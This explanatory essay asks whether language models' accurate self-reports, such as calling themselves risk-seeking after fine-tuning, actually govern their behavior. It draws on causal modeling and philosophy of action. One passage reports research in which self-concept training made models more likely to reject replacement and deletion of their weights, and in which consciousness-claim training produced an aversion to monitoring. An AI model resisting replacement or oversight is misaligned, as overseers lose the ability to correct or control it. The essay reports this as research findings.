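# Self-prediction versus self-regulation in language models

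## What self-prediction and self-regulation mean for a language model

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can describe themselves, sometimes accurately. For example, a model can forecast how it will answer a question or describe a habit that its developers trained into it. *Self-prediction* means producing self-descriptions that match what the model does. A model could do this well without any *self-regulation*, in which the self-description, or an internal state behind it, shapes or corrects the behavior.

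The example used throughout is an experiment in which researchers train a language model further on questions with two options, such as 50 dollars for certain or a coin flip for 120 dollars. The training answers always pick the gamble. No training question is about the model itself, but when the researchers later ask the model about itself, its answers describe it as risk-seeking. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, ran a version of this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. They asked the model "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They also asked it to guess how its training had changed its choices between lotteries and to rate its risk predispositions from 0 to 100. They classified every answer to the held-out questions as self-aware. Jan Betley and colleagues had first demonstrated this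 effect, called behavioral self-awareness, earlier that year.

Two different models could pass this test. In the first, training made the model more likely to choose the gamble and more likely to answer "risk" to questions about itself, but the answer plays no part in the choice. In the second, training gave the model a description of itself as a risk-taker, and its choices depend partly on that description. A researcher could not tell the two apart using only lottery questions and questionnaires. If the researcher could alter whatever makes each model answer "risk-seeking" so that it answered "cautious", and leave the rest of the network unchanged, the first model would keep taking the coin flip, while the second would take the 50 dollars more often.

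### Inside the model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, usually billions of numbers set during training. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. In the risk experiment, fine-tuning raises the probability of whichever letter stands for the gamble.

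Adjusting all the weights is expensive, so researchers often train a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) instead, a small addition to weights that they leave frozen. Where a layer of the network would multiply its input x by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer computes

h = (W + (α/r) BA) x

Here B is a matrix with d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only A and B, which cuts the number of trainable values from dk to r(d + k). For a square matrix with 4,000 rows and a rank r of 1, that means training 8,000 values instead of 16 million. At rank 1, B is a single column of numbers, and the adapter can only add a multiple of that column to the layer's original output. Bozoukov and colleagues found that one rank-1 adapter in one layer was enough to produce the risk-seeking self-reports. Such a small change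 leaves little room for learning an elaborate self-model from scratch, though it might activate one that the network already contained.

The *prompt* is the text that a model receives before it produces any output. It often includes a system prompt, in which whoever deploys the model assigns it a role or sets rules. The *context window* is all the text the network can use when it computes the next token. It contains the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and everything the model has written so far, so a model's own words become part of its input. These words normally don't carry over to a new conversation, and the conversation doesn't change the model's weights.

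The network computes long lists of numbers, its *internal activations*, between input and output. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its result to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. Concepts sometimes correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, so a researcher may be able to decode from the activations whether a question concerns risk. Decoding shows that the information is present, but a researcher has to intervene in the computation to find out whether the network uses it.

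*Activation steering* adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. A common way to get the vector is to record activations under two contrasting conditions and subtract one average from the other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took 25 questions that a model had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence. They used the difference between the average activations on the two sets as a "high-confidence" vector, then added multiples of it to the residual stream while the model worked on other questions. In the risk case, Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single steering vector, extracted from the adapter's effect on the activations, and got the same self-reports.

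*Ablation* instead removes something to see what depends on it. To ablate a direction q of length 1 from an activation vector x, researchers replace x with x − (x · q)q, which has no component along q. If the model then stops taking gambles, the gambling depended on that direction. A null result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues caution, an identified direction may be only one of several ways a network represents a concept, so the behavior can survive through the others.

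### The sentence, the state behind it and the disposition

The remark that a model "knows it is risk-seeking" runs together three things that can come apart.

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave a certain way in certain situations. The fine-tuned model has a disposition to prefer gambles to sure payments, and a researcher can measure it by counting how often the model gambles over a few hundred new lotteries, without asking the model about itself. A *self-report* is text in which a model describes or predicts its own behavior, such as the word "risk" or the rating 90. A *self-representation* is an internal state that carries information about the model's own tendencies and that the model uses to produce its self-reports.

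What a model writes about itself can change while its disposition and its self-representation stay the same. A model may give inconsistent answers when it has to describe itself in one word and then with a number, and a model trained to deny having preferences could write that it has none and still choose the coin flip every time. A disposition can also exist without a self-representation. If fine-tuning only raised the probability of choosing the option with the larger prize, the network would not need an internal state representing that it, rather than some other chooser, likes gambles.

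The self-representation is the hardest of these to define, because the term has a thin reading and a rich one. On the thin reading, it is any internal state that feeds the self-report and carries the right information. A general "risk" direction would qualify, even if it also led the model to describe its user as a gambler. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) use a much richer sense. Their "self-conception" is a representation of what the word "I" refers to, which the model uses to identify some object or process as itself and to judge whether that thing would survive a given change. The thin sense is more useful for most of the experiments on risk because it assumes so little, but it creates a problem when a single direction makes both the gamble and the word "risk" more probable. The self-representation and the cause of the disposition may then be the same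 state, so steering along that direction cannot show that the choice depends on anything like a self-description.

A questionnaire is much cheaper than a full behavioral evaluation, so practitioners often skip these distinctions and treat a model's answers as a stand-in for its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, point out that this assumes one disposition underlies both what a model reports and what it does. They see several possible explanations when the two disagree. The report and the behavior may come from different internal representations, or from a shared representation that the network converts into a rating in one setting and an action in another. Or the questionnaire and the task may never have put the model into comparable states, in which case the method caused the mismatch. The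 right explanation can't be determined from inputs and outputs alone. Based on their steering experiments, they also call matching outputs weak evidence of a shared disposition.

Self-prediction is a match between a model's self-reports and its behavior, and it can be scored by comparing the two. A self-report *tracks* a behavior when it varies with the behavior, whatever the cause. A self-report or self-representation *governs* a behavior when changing it would change the behavior. Self-regulation requires governing, but it does not require accuracy. For example, suppose a model describes itself as careful but takes nine gambles in ten, and would take all ten if a researcher removed the description. The model regulates itself to some extent, because the description reduces its gambling, even though it predicts its own behavior badly.

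### Three routes from a self-description to behavior

A self-description could influence what a model does through its training data, through its prompt, or internally, with no written report at all.

In the training route, developers train a model on statements about itself to change its dispositions. This reverses the opening experiment. Developers would train a model on sentences such as "I prefer gambles to sure payments", include no lotteries, and then test whether it takes the coin flip. Hao and Ho did something similar with statements about identity. They fine-tuned open models on short dialogues stating what "I" refers to, and screened out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment. Models that had learned to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely, on average, to reject a proposal to replace those weights and delete every copy.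 In other work, researchers fine-tuned models on claims of consciousness and observed preferences that the training text did not state, including an aversion to monitoring and a desire for persistent memory. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the shift was largest in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models.

Such results show that training a model on sentences about itself can help make those sentences true, but they do not show that the model's later self-reports have any effect. After training, only the changed weights remain, and they might produce the new choices and the new self-reports independently.

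In the prompt route, a written description affects later output. If a researcher asks the fine-tuned model about its attitude to risk and then offers it a lottery in the same conversation, the answer "risk-seeking" is in the context window when the model chooses and can affect the choice as any other text can. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) call this within-session context priming in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They distinguish it from common-cause coupling, in which a stable state of the model shapes both the report and the behavior, so the two can agree even across separate conversations. Reasoning text also belongs to the prompt route, because a model that reasons in writing before it answers may write that it likes risk, and that remark becomes input for the answer.

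A description can guide a model's choices even if it is false or someone else wrote it. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), researchers wrote eight short personas, ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking, and added them to the system prompts of 400 agents. Each persona stated an attitude to risk and an intention for risky choices. The agents then played 120 rounds of a foraging game that no persona mentioned. Agents with more risk-seeking personas generally showed a greater measured appetite for risk, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match in order). This is strong evidence that descriptions in a prompt can govern choices, but weaker evidence about self-regulation, because the researchers supplied the descriptions and the models may have treated them as instructions.

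In the internal route, which involves no report, a state that encodes the fine-tuned model's own appetite for risk would become active as the model processes a lottery question, and later layers would use that state to compute the probability of each option. The best-known evidence for this kind of mechanism concerns confidence. Kumaran and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. In the model they steered, adding the high-confidence vector made abstentions less frequent, and adding its opposite made them more frequent. They call this metacognitive control, which means using a signal about one's own cognitive state to regulate behavior, rather than only monitoring that state. It is unclear how far the finding applies to the risk example, because confidence varies with the question, whereas an appetite for risk is a standing trait. A network might have a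 mechanism for using the first but not the second.

Evidence for one route is only weak evidence for the others. Starting a fresh conversation removes any influence a written self-report had through the prompt, but not the effects of training. An internal self-representation could operate even in a conversation where nobody mentions risk. Researchers need access to the activations to test for it directly, and developers of closed models seldom give outsiders that access.

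### Professed values

The same distinctions apply when a model writes "I care about honesty". The sentence may be sincere, in that it fits the internal state it draws on, and accurate, in that the model is in fact honest. But training on honest answers may have produced the honesty and the sentence separately, and the sentence and the state behind it may play no part in making the model honest. In that case, they would not help keep the model honest if its honesty started to fail. Anthropic, which develops Claude, argues in the constitution it wrote to shape Claude's character that values an agent has examined and endorsed are more robust than imposed ones and can work "like a keel". Anthropic hopes that such values will govern Claude's behavior, but an accurate self-report is not enough to show that they do. Anthropic also concedes in the constitution that its models may have flawed values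 without being aware of it, and that Claude may be unsure whether its introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it.

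## Why an accurate self-report does not show that the report affects behavior

When a model fine-tuned to gamble calls itself risk-seeking, its self-report matches its behavior. The report affects the behavior only if changing the report would change what the model chooses. Several causal structures produce equally accurate reports, but the report affects behavior in only some of them, so accuracy alone cannot show which structure a model has.

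Hans Reichenbach addressed the general form of this problem in a 1956 book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains. He held that if two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), then either A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event causes both. A falling barometer often precedes a storm but does not cause it, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. If the pressure drops and a faulty barometer fails to register it, the storm is just as likely to come. In the same way, a common cause could produce both a model's choices and its accurate self-report, without the report influencing the choices.

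### Causal structures that yield accurate reports

Let D stand for the disposition researchers try to install by fine-tuning, R for the model's self-report, and B for its behavior when it faces a lottery. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another.

In the simplest structure, R ← D → B, training (D) shapes the report (R) and the choice (B) along separate paths. The report and the choice agree because training shaped both, and neither affects the other.

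The report can also come between the training and the choice (D → R → B). In this prompt route, the model's own answer affects its next choice. Something similar seems to happen in people. *Don't Ask* (2026), a paper on what language models' numeric self-ratings measure and whether they can be trusted, cites psychological research in which asking people about a behavior changed how often they performed it.

 

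However, that kind of experiment varies the question, which might affect behavior regardless of the answer. To isolate the answer's effect, a researcher would have to ask every model the same question and vary only the reply in its context window.

The report can also follow from the behavior, D → B → R. Suppose a model chooses between ten pairs of options, and the researcher then asks about its attitude to risk in the same conversation. The choices are still in the context window, so the model can count how often it chose the gamble and describe itself accordingly. Anyone who read the transcript could write the same description, so the report needs no special access to the model's internal states. The report also can't have affected the choices it describes, because they came first, although it could affect later ones.

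Finally, training might change one internal state, S, that the network uses both when it describes itself and when it chooses (D → S, S → R and S → B). Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a likely case in Gemma 3 12B, another open model from Google. They trained a low-rank adapter in a single layer on risky or safe choices, then recorded the vectors it added while the model processed a training example and an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these vectors lay along one direction, so the adapter did roughly the same thing whatever the text. When they trained a single vector on the choices instead, it also produced the matching self-descriptions. They suggest that the model already had a general representation of the concept, which its circuits for many tasks could use.

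Giving the questionnaire and the lotteries in separate conversations rules out only the two structures that depend on the context window. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore treat any agreement that remains as a sign of shared training, and they warn against concluding that the report affected the behavior.

### Observing a report and setting it

Causal modeling distinguishes two probabilities. P(B | R) is the probability of a behavior given that a researcher has observed a certain report, and P(B | do(R)) is its probability if the researcher intervenes to set the report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as overriding the process that normally determines it while leaving the processes that determine every other variable unchanged. An observed report is therefore evidence about its causes and anything else they produce, but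 a report set by the researcher is not.

In a numerical example from the same entry, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, which she cannot detect. With the deficiency, she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine. Without it, both chances are 10%. If an observer sees her eat a banana, her probability of a migraine is about 65%, because the banana is a sign of the deficiency. If someone hands her a banana at random and she eats it, the probability is 26%, the same as if she had not eaten one.

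The most direct way to test whether a language model's written report affects its choices is to insert the report into the model's own turn in the conversation, then offer it a lottery. Training the model to write "cautious" isolates the report's effect much less well, because the changed weights may also affect its choices directly.

Changing the text of a self-report also does not show whether the model's internal state affects its behavior. If a researcher inserts the word "cautious" and the model keeps gambling, the word did not control that choice, but a self-representation inside the network still might have.

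### A worked example

Suppose D is 1 for models that researchers trained to gamble and 0 for models they trained to play safe, with equal numbers of each. R is 1 if the model reports that it is risk-seeking, and B is 1 if it takes the gamble. In the common-cause structure, let R match D with probability 0.9 and let B match D with probability 0.9, independently of each other once D is given. The report and the behavior agree when both match D or both fail to:

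P(R = B) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A researcher who sees a model describe itself as risk-seeking can therefore expect it to gamble with probability 0.82. The report makes it 90% likely that the model had the risk-seeking training, and a model with that training usually gambles. But suppose the researcher forces every model to report that it is risk-seeking. Half of them still had the cautious training, and the forced report does nothing to change that:

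P(B = 1 | do(R = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The chain could instead be D → R → B, where R matches D with probability 0.9 and B matches R with probability 0.82. The report and behavior again agree 82% of the time, but forcing R = 1 now makes the model gamble 82% of the time.

No amount of data on R and B alone can separate these two structures. Under both, out of 1,000 models, on average 410 will call themselves risk-seeking and gamble, 410 will call themselves cautious and play safe, and 90 will fall into each of the two mismatched groups. Because the data are equally probable under both structures, they favor neither. Someone who thought the common-cause structure twice as likely as the chain before seeing the data should still think so afterwards.

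Knowing D helps distinguish the two structures, and researchers know D if they kept a record of the training. In the common-cause structure, B matches D in 90% of cases. In the chain, B matches D when both links hold or both fail, which gives 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. The difference is larger among models whose reports contradict their training. Of the models trained to gamble that call themselves cautious, 90% still gamble in the common-cause structure, compared with 18% in the chain.

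This works only if no unmeasured state affects both the report and the behavior. Suppose an internal state S matches D with probability 0.9, the report copies S exactly, and the behavior matches S with probability 0.82. If S is not measured, the data on D, R and B are identical to those from the chain, even though the written report has no effect on the behavior. The table compares all four structures. For the model that reports its past choices, the assumed probabilities are 0.9 that the choice matches D and 0.82 that the report matches the choice.

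| Structure | R agrees with B | R matches D | B matches D | B = 1 after forcing R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training acts on report and choice separately | 82% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Report affects choice | 82% | 90% | 75.6% | 82% |
| Model reports its past choices | 82% | 75.6% | 90% | 50% |
| Hidden state feeds report and choice | 82% | 90% | 75.6% | 50% |

Knowing that a report came before the behavior doesn't show that it affected the behavior either. Judea Pearl proved that, under certain assumptions, probabilities and time order together identify a unique causal structure. One of those assumptions is that the variables have no unmeasured common causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models notes. In a neural network, many internal activations could be unmeasured common causes of the report and the behavior, because activations precede every word of output.

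Even when a common cause is measured, the result can mislead if the measurement is too coarse. Two models labeled "trained to gamble" may differ in how strongly they prefer gambles. The one with the stronger preference is more likely both to take the coin flip and to write "risk" in its self-report. Reports would therefore predict choices within the group even if they did not affect them. The wording of the prompt can also be a common cause. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it, which can shift the self-report, the behavior or both.

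In the common-cause structure, the reports are still an easy and fairly reliable way to find out which models gamble, but they would not work as a means of control. If a developer forced every model to describe itself as cautious, half would still gamble, and no one could use the reports to tell which half.

### Accurate reports without a self-model

In each of these structures, the report draws on the model's training, its choices or an internal state behind them, but a report may be accurate without drawing on any of these. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad compares a model whose reports depend on its internal state with one whose reports depend only on the prompt and the name of the state in question. For any model of the first kind, one can construct a model of the second kind that gives each answer to each prompt with the same probability as the first, so their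 reports would be equally accurate. Only a change to the internal state could tell them apart, because it would alter the first model's reports but not the second's.

Konrad also tested what three open models rely on when predicting their own answers. The experiment used activation steering to push each model toward joy, anger, fear or calm, and recorded its answers to questions about its current state. The unsteered model then predicted what it would write under, for example, joy steering, after reading four example answers that in fact came from anger steering. Konrad scored each prediction by its word overlap with the anger-steered answer minus its word overlap with the joy-steered one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

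Without examples, the average scores were between −0.025 and −0.012, so the predictions were slightly closer to the correct answers. With the misleading examples, the averages rose to 0.030 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.044 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.114 in Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt correctly identified the source of the examples and told the model to ignore their content, the scores were no longer distinguishable from zero.

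The predictions were poor from the start, since a perfect copy of the correct answer would have scored between −0.96 and −0.75. The experiment therefore shows that examples in a prompt can sway a self-report, which is a weaker result than finding an accurate report made without relying on a self-model. Only the formal argument shows that such reports are possible. The test also concerned what a model would write in a hypothetical state, and a report on a disposition the model already has from training may work differently.

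### Objections

Researchers find that a model calls itself risk-seeking after they train it to gamble and cautious after they train it to play safe. This change does not show that the report is part of the process by which training changes behavior.

A common cause would also make the report and the behavior shift together. In the common-cause version of the worked example, changing D from 0 to 1 raises the probabilities of a risk-seeking report and of a gamble from 10% to 90%. In the chain, the report shifts by the same amount, and the probability of a gamble rises from 24.4% to 75.6%. Because the researchers choose the training, the experiment establishes that training affects both the report and the behavior, but it provides no evidence that one affects the other. Such a shift can easily arise. When Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector on choices, the self-descriptions changed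 too, although nothing in the training required them. The objection would be much stronger if holding the report fixed stopped training from affecting the choices, which would happen in the chain but not in the common-cause structure.

A different objection is that if a single internal state produces both the self-report and the gamble, then changing that state changes the behavior. The state therefore looks like a self-representation that controls behavior, which is what self-regulation requires.

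A choice counts as self-regulation if information about the model itself governs it, but not if the governing state is merely a disposition that the model can also put into words. Hunger, for example, makes a person eat and also makes them say "I'm hungry", but they would eat without ever forming a belief about being hungry. In the same way, a state that favors gambles could directly raise the probability that the model chooses a coin flip, and the network could read out the same state when asked what it prefers. Suppressing that state would make the model more cautious, but only by removing its preference for gambles.

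Wang and colleagues offer some evidence on what the shared state represents. They took the vector from a model they had trained to play safe and looked at which words it would make more probable if the network turned it directly into output. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages, along with "clarinet". These words suggest a general concept of caution, and none suggests a description of the model as cautious. The method is rough, because later layers could combine the vector with information about whom the question concerns. Still, the claim that the vector is a self-representation in more than the thin sense needs further evidence. In the thin sense, almost any disposition that a model can report would count as self-regulation, and the term would add little to saying that the model has the disposition and can describe it.

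Confidence is a harder case for this reply. A signal that the model is likely to get a question wrong is about the model's own performance, so a model that uses this signal to decide whether to abstain comes closer to self-regulation than one with a general tendency to be cautious.

The opposite worry is that the distinction is empty. If a self-representation governed a model's choices, it would be one of the causes of the model's gambling, and therefore part of its disposition to gamble. Asking whether the self-representation governs that disposition would then mean asking whether something causes itself.

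It is true that a part does not cause the whole it belongs to. The philosopher David Lewis, who analyzed causation in terms of what would otherwise have happened, therefore restricted his analysis to distinct events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Reichenbach, typing the letters L-e-w does not cause typing "Lewis" because the first is part of the second. A governing self-representation would be part of what underlies the disposition. But the effect in question is the particular choice, such as taking the coin flip in the next lottery, and that choice is a separate event from the state that precedes it.

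A model's self-representation can also make its own contribution to behavior alongside other causes. Suppose a model gambles partly because training made large prizes attractive to it and partly because it represents itself as a risk-taker. A researcher might erase the self-representation and leave the attraction to large prizes in place, or do the reverse. If the model gambles less in both cases, both contribute to the gambling, but only the self-representation is information about the model itself. The distinction matters to a developer because correcting the model's view of itself would reduce gambling in this model but not in one that gambles only because it is attracted to large prizes.

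A debate about the human mind raises a similar difficulty. As Blanchard (2023) describes it, Michael Baumgartner argued that an intervention on a mental property would have to change it while holding its physical basis fixed, which is impossible. Mental properties distinct from physical ones would then have no effects, if causes are things one can intervene on. James Woodward replied with a revised account of intervention that allows such properties to have effects. Testing whether a self-representation affects a choice requires less, because a researcher may change the activations that make up the self-representation and has to hold fixed only the rest of what produces the choice.

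Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's representation of its own attitude to risk can be changed without changing its preference for gambles, and the answer may differ between models. Kocielnik and colleagues found steering directions that changed models' reports about risk without changing their choices, and others that changed their choices without changing their reports. This shows that the outputs can vary independently, but not yet that the self-representation and the preference are separate inside the network. If every intervention that changed one also changed the other by a corresponding amount, there would be no reason to say that the model regulates itself, only that it prefers gambles and can report that preference.

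## How philosophy and psychology separate knowing oneself from governing oneself

People can also describe themselves accurately without the description affecting what they do. A heavy smoker who says "I'll have another one before lunch" is usually right, but saying so doesn't make her smoke. If she says "I won't smoke before lunch" and then doesn't, saying so may have helped her resist. Philosophers have developed several ways to tell these cases apart, and researchers on memory and control have made a similar distinction.

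### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man comes home with margarine. The man made a mistake in what he bought, while the detective made one in what he wrote. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the detective fixes a mismatch by changing his list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket.

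The example provides a test for any self-description, which is whether the description or the behavior should change when the two disagree. A careful shopper's list and a careful detective's record both match the purchases almost always, so only the mismatches distinguish them. A self-prediction is like the detective's record, and a self-description that governs behavior is like the shopper's list.

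Anscombe drew the same contrast between sentences about the future. "I am going to fail this exam" may be an estimate based on evidence, such as poor marks, or an expression of an intention based on whatever makes failing attractive to the speaker. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* notes that Anscombe does not at first build her account on this contrast and does not argue for that choice. She relies instead on a special sense of the question "Why?", which asks for a reason for acting and applies to a sentence about one's own future action only if the sentence expresses an intention.

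Sometimes the shopper's list is at fault. In Anscombe's example, a man goes shopping in Oxford with "tackle for catching sharks" on his list, and nobody would blame his shopping when he came home without it. Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) describes a harder case, in which one representation both describes and directs. A honeybee's dance indicates where nectar is and directs other bees there. If there is no nectar at that spot, the dance was wrong, but if a bee flies somewhere else, the bee made the mistake. A state inside a language model could have the same double role. The test still works if researchers ask whether the state or the behavior is at fault in each mismatch, instead of trying to classify the whole state as either a description or a directive.

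Frost (2012) objects to the idea of direction of fit because it makes judging and acting look like mirror images when they differ in other ways. Frost keeps Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance, but explains it by norms that partly constitute the mental activity. The test therefore depends on what people ought to correct, and what they actually correct is only evidence of this. For example, a shopper who notices the margarine but can't be bothered to go back has still made a mistake. With a language model, an experiment can establish which side changes, but it is less clear what would make either correction the right one.

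### Predicting an action and deciding on it

Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, considered how a person goes from being unsure what she will do to knowing it. She makes up her mind, and may learn nothing new about her habits in doing so. Ogleznev (2011), in *Intentionality in Herbert Harts legal philosophy*, restates their thesis that a person's certainty about her own voluntary actions does not rest on evidence and is necessarily connected with deciding to act and with acting intentionally. Hampshire and Hart also thought that someone who claims to know from evidence what she will do is treating the action as if it were not up to her.

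Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, accepts that predicting and deciding are distinct but denies that one excludes the other. She separates them by the questions they answer. Anyone could ask whether I *will* lose a match, and evidence settles the answer, but only I can settle whether *to* lose it, using whatever I think counts for or against losing. In one of her examples, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him they will make him decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, but he still has to decide to go if he is to walk intentionally.

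Her counterexample to the stronger claim is a person whose best friend is sure that she will adopt a child. Because she trusts her friend's judgment, she becomes confident that she will, although she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. She doesn't have to put the prediction out of her mind as she works towards the decision, and if anything it looks increasingly well founded.

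The most technical defense of the opposing view concerns betting. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* examines an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that a person who is deliberating cannot assign probabilities to her own options. Suppose she would need a gain of more than 3 dollars to get off the couch and go for a walk. A ticket that costs 6 dollars and pays 10 if she walks would earn her 4, so she should buy it and walk. The same is true of a ticket that costs 96 dollars and pays 100. Paying 96 dollars for a chance at 100 would normally show that she was nearly certain of winning, but here it shows only that she controls the outcome.

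This makes bets a poor way to measure how likely she thinks she is to walk, but she may still have a view on the matter. Alan Hájek rejects the betting argument and several others in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). Levi defends the thesis against Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, and Katia Vavova replies to Hájek in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that he overlooked its most plausible version. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price think that the thesis has a valid core and that the dispute is partly about terminology. On either view, forecasting a choice is different from making it.

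### The gambler's two views of himself

Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who sincerely resolves to quit and then, near the gaming table, finds that the resolution no longer holds him back. Richard Moran made this gambler a central example in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). The gambler's history of broken resolutions is good evidence of what he is likely to do, but it does not settle what to do, which he still has to decide. Moran's *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004) calls the question of what he is likely to do theoretical, meaning that a person answers it by discovering a state of mind he already has. It calls the question of what to do deliberative, meaning that he answers it by committing himself.

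Each kind of answer can be a way of avoiding the other. If the gambler says "I know what I'm like" and sits down at the table, he treats his own choice as something he can only predict. He makes a different mistake if he says "I've decided to stop" and ignores his record, because he assumes the decision will take effect without further effort. In Hieronymi's reading, Sartre's gambler makes this second mistake, expecting the decision to settle his future without "ongoing upkeep".

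Moran connects the deliberative question with what he calls transparency. To find out whether she believes it will rain, a person normally thinks about the weather rather than about herself. In the risk example, a model could likewise answer "Do you prefer the gamble?" by comparing the two options. Its report would then match its choices because the same comparison produced both, even if the model contained no information about its own tendencies.

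However, people often can't learn their attitudes this way. A patient may accept her therapist's evidence that she believes her brother betrayed her, yet find no sign of betrayal when she thinks about what he did. Moran agrees that logic does not guarantee transparency. He treats it as a standard for rational attitudes, and he thinks a person is estranged from a belief she can discover only from evidence about herself. Corbi (2007) argues that much of what Moran explains by an interplay between the two attitudes happens within deliberation, which leaves the theoretical attitude a marginal role. The gambler's case is the best reply, because his record bears on what he should do tonight and he could learn it the way a stranger would.

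An accurate self-prediction can help a person act better. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but predicts that he will put it off forever. He might make a side bet to give himself a stronger incentive, or turn down the invitation. In both cases he has to plan around his future self as he would around an unreliable colleague. A prediction can also serve as an excuse. In an example Hieronymi takes from Stephen White, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets, so he tells a friend's secret now to impress a popular crowd, on the grounds that he would have let it slip eventually. In another version, he tells it early because a later slip would do the friend more harm. According to White, the two versions differ because people should not use their expected failings to gain benefits they would otherwise have to give up.

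### Expectations that help bring about the act

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), David Velleman argued that predicting an action and bringing it about can be the same activity, whereas the accounts above keep them separate even where one informs the other. He begins with a woman who is walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly can't remember why, and stops until she remembers. Velleman's explanation is that people want to understand what they are doing, and an easy way to satisfy that desire is to do what they already expect to do. When she thinks "I'm going home now", this desire adds to her other motives for going home. Velleman sees an intention as an expectation that a person forms because she wants it to come true, and that helps to bring about what she expects. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* treats the link between deciding and expecting as common ground among several theories, including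 Velleman's, because a decision implies a belief about what one will do.

Some simple algebra shows why such expectations are hard to recognize from accuracy alone. Let p be the probability that an agent assigns to its own gambling, and suppose that its actual probability of gambling is

f(p) = a + bp

where b measures how much the prediction affects the behavior. The prediction is accurate when f(p) = p, which for b below 1 gives p = a/(1 − b). An agent with a = 0.3 and b = 0 gambles 30% of the time whatever it predicts. An agent with a = 0.15 and b = 0.5 also gambles 30% of the time when it predicts 30%. Both are perfectly accurate. If a researcher changes the prediction to 90%, the first agent still gambles 30% of the time, but the second now gambles 60% of the time. In the extreme case where a = 0 and b = 1, every prediction comes true, so the agent could adopt any of them without making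 an error. Velleman calls this kind of latitude epistemic freedom.

However, some self-fulfilling expectations are clearly not intentions. An insomniac who expects to lie awake may worry about it and lie awake as a result, and a nervous speaker may stumble over a word because she expected to. Velleman can reply that neither formed the expectation out of a desire for it to come true, and that anxiety fulfilled it rather than a desire to act as expected. This is a good reply, but it means that a positive value of b is not sufficient for self-regulation, because how the prediction affects the behavior also matters.

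### Living up to a self-description

Victoria McGeer argues in *Is "Self-Knowledge" an Empirical Problem?* (1996) that people are usually right about what they believe, want and care about because they regulate their behavior to fit what they have claimed. They do not need an especially clear view of their own minds. Suppose someone tells her friends that she doesn't hold grudges. Her friends can now hold her to that, so the next time one of them lets her down, she has a new reason to forgive him. Her claim works more like a promise than a forecast, and keeping it true takes continued effort.

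However, people often fail to live up to their sincere self-descriptions. An employer may believe, and often say, that he judges applicants only on merit, yet still favor people who resemble him. Saying so might even make his bias worse by reassuring him that he needn't check for it. Nor can anyone make it true that she has a headache by living up to the claim. McGeer's account is therefore most plausible when limited to attitudes that show up in a pattern of conduct, which excludes sensations. For these attitudes, McGeer can say that people lose authority when they fail to live up to their self-descriptions. Once colleagues point out the employer's record, he must either change how he hires or withdraw the claim. If he does neither, they have good reason to stop taking his word for it. If the account is right, self-descriptions should be more reliable where people can notice and correct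 a lapse, which researchers could test.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists who study how people manage their own learning make a related distinction. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides a cognitive system into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which contains a model of that work. *Monitoring* is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. *Control* is the flow in the other direction, which starts, stops or changes what the object level does. A student learning French vocabulary monitors her learning when she judges how well she knows each word, and exercises control when she uses those judgments to choose which words to study again.

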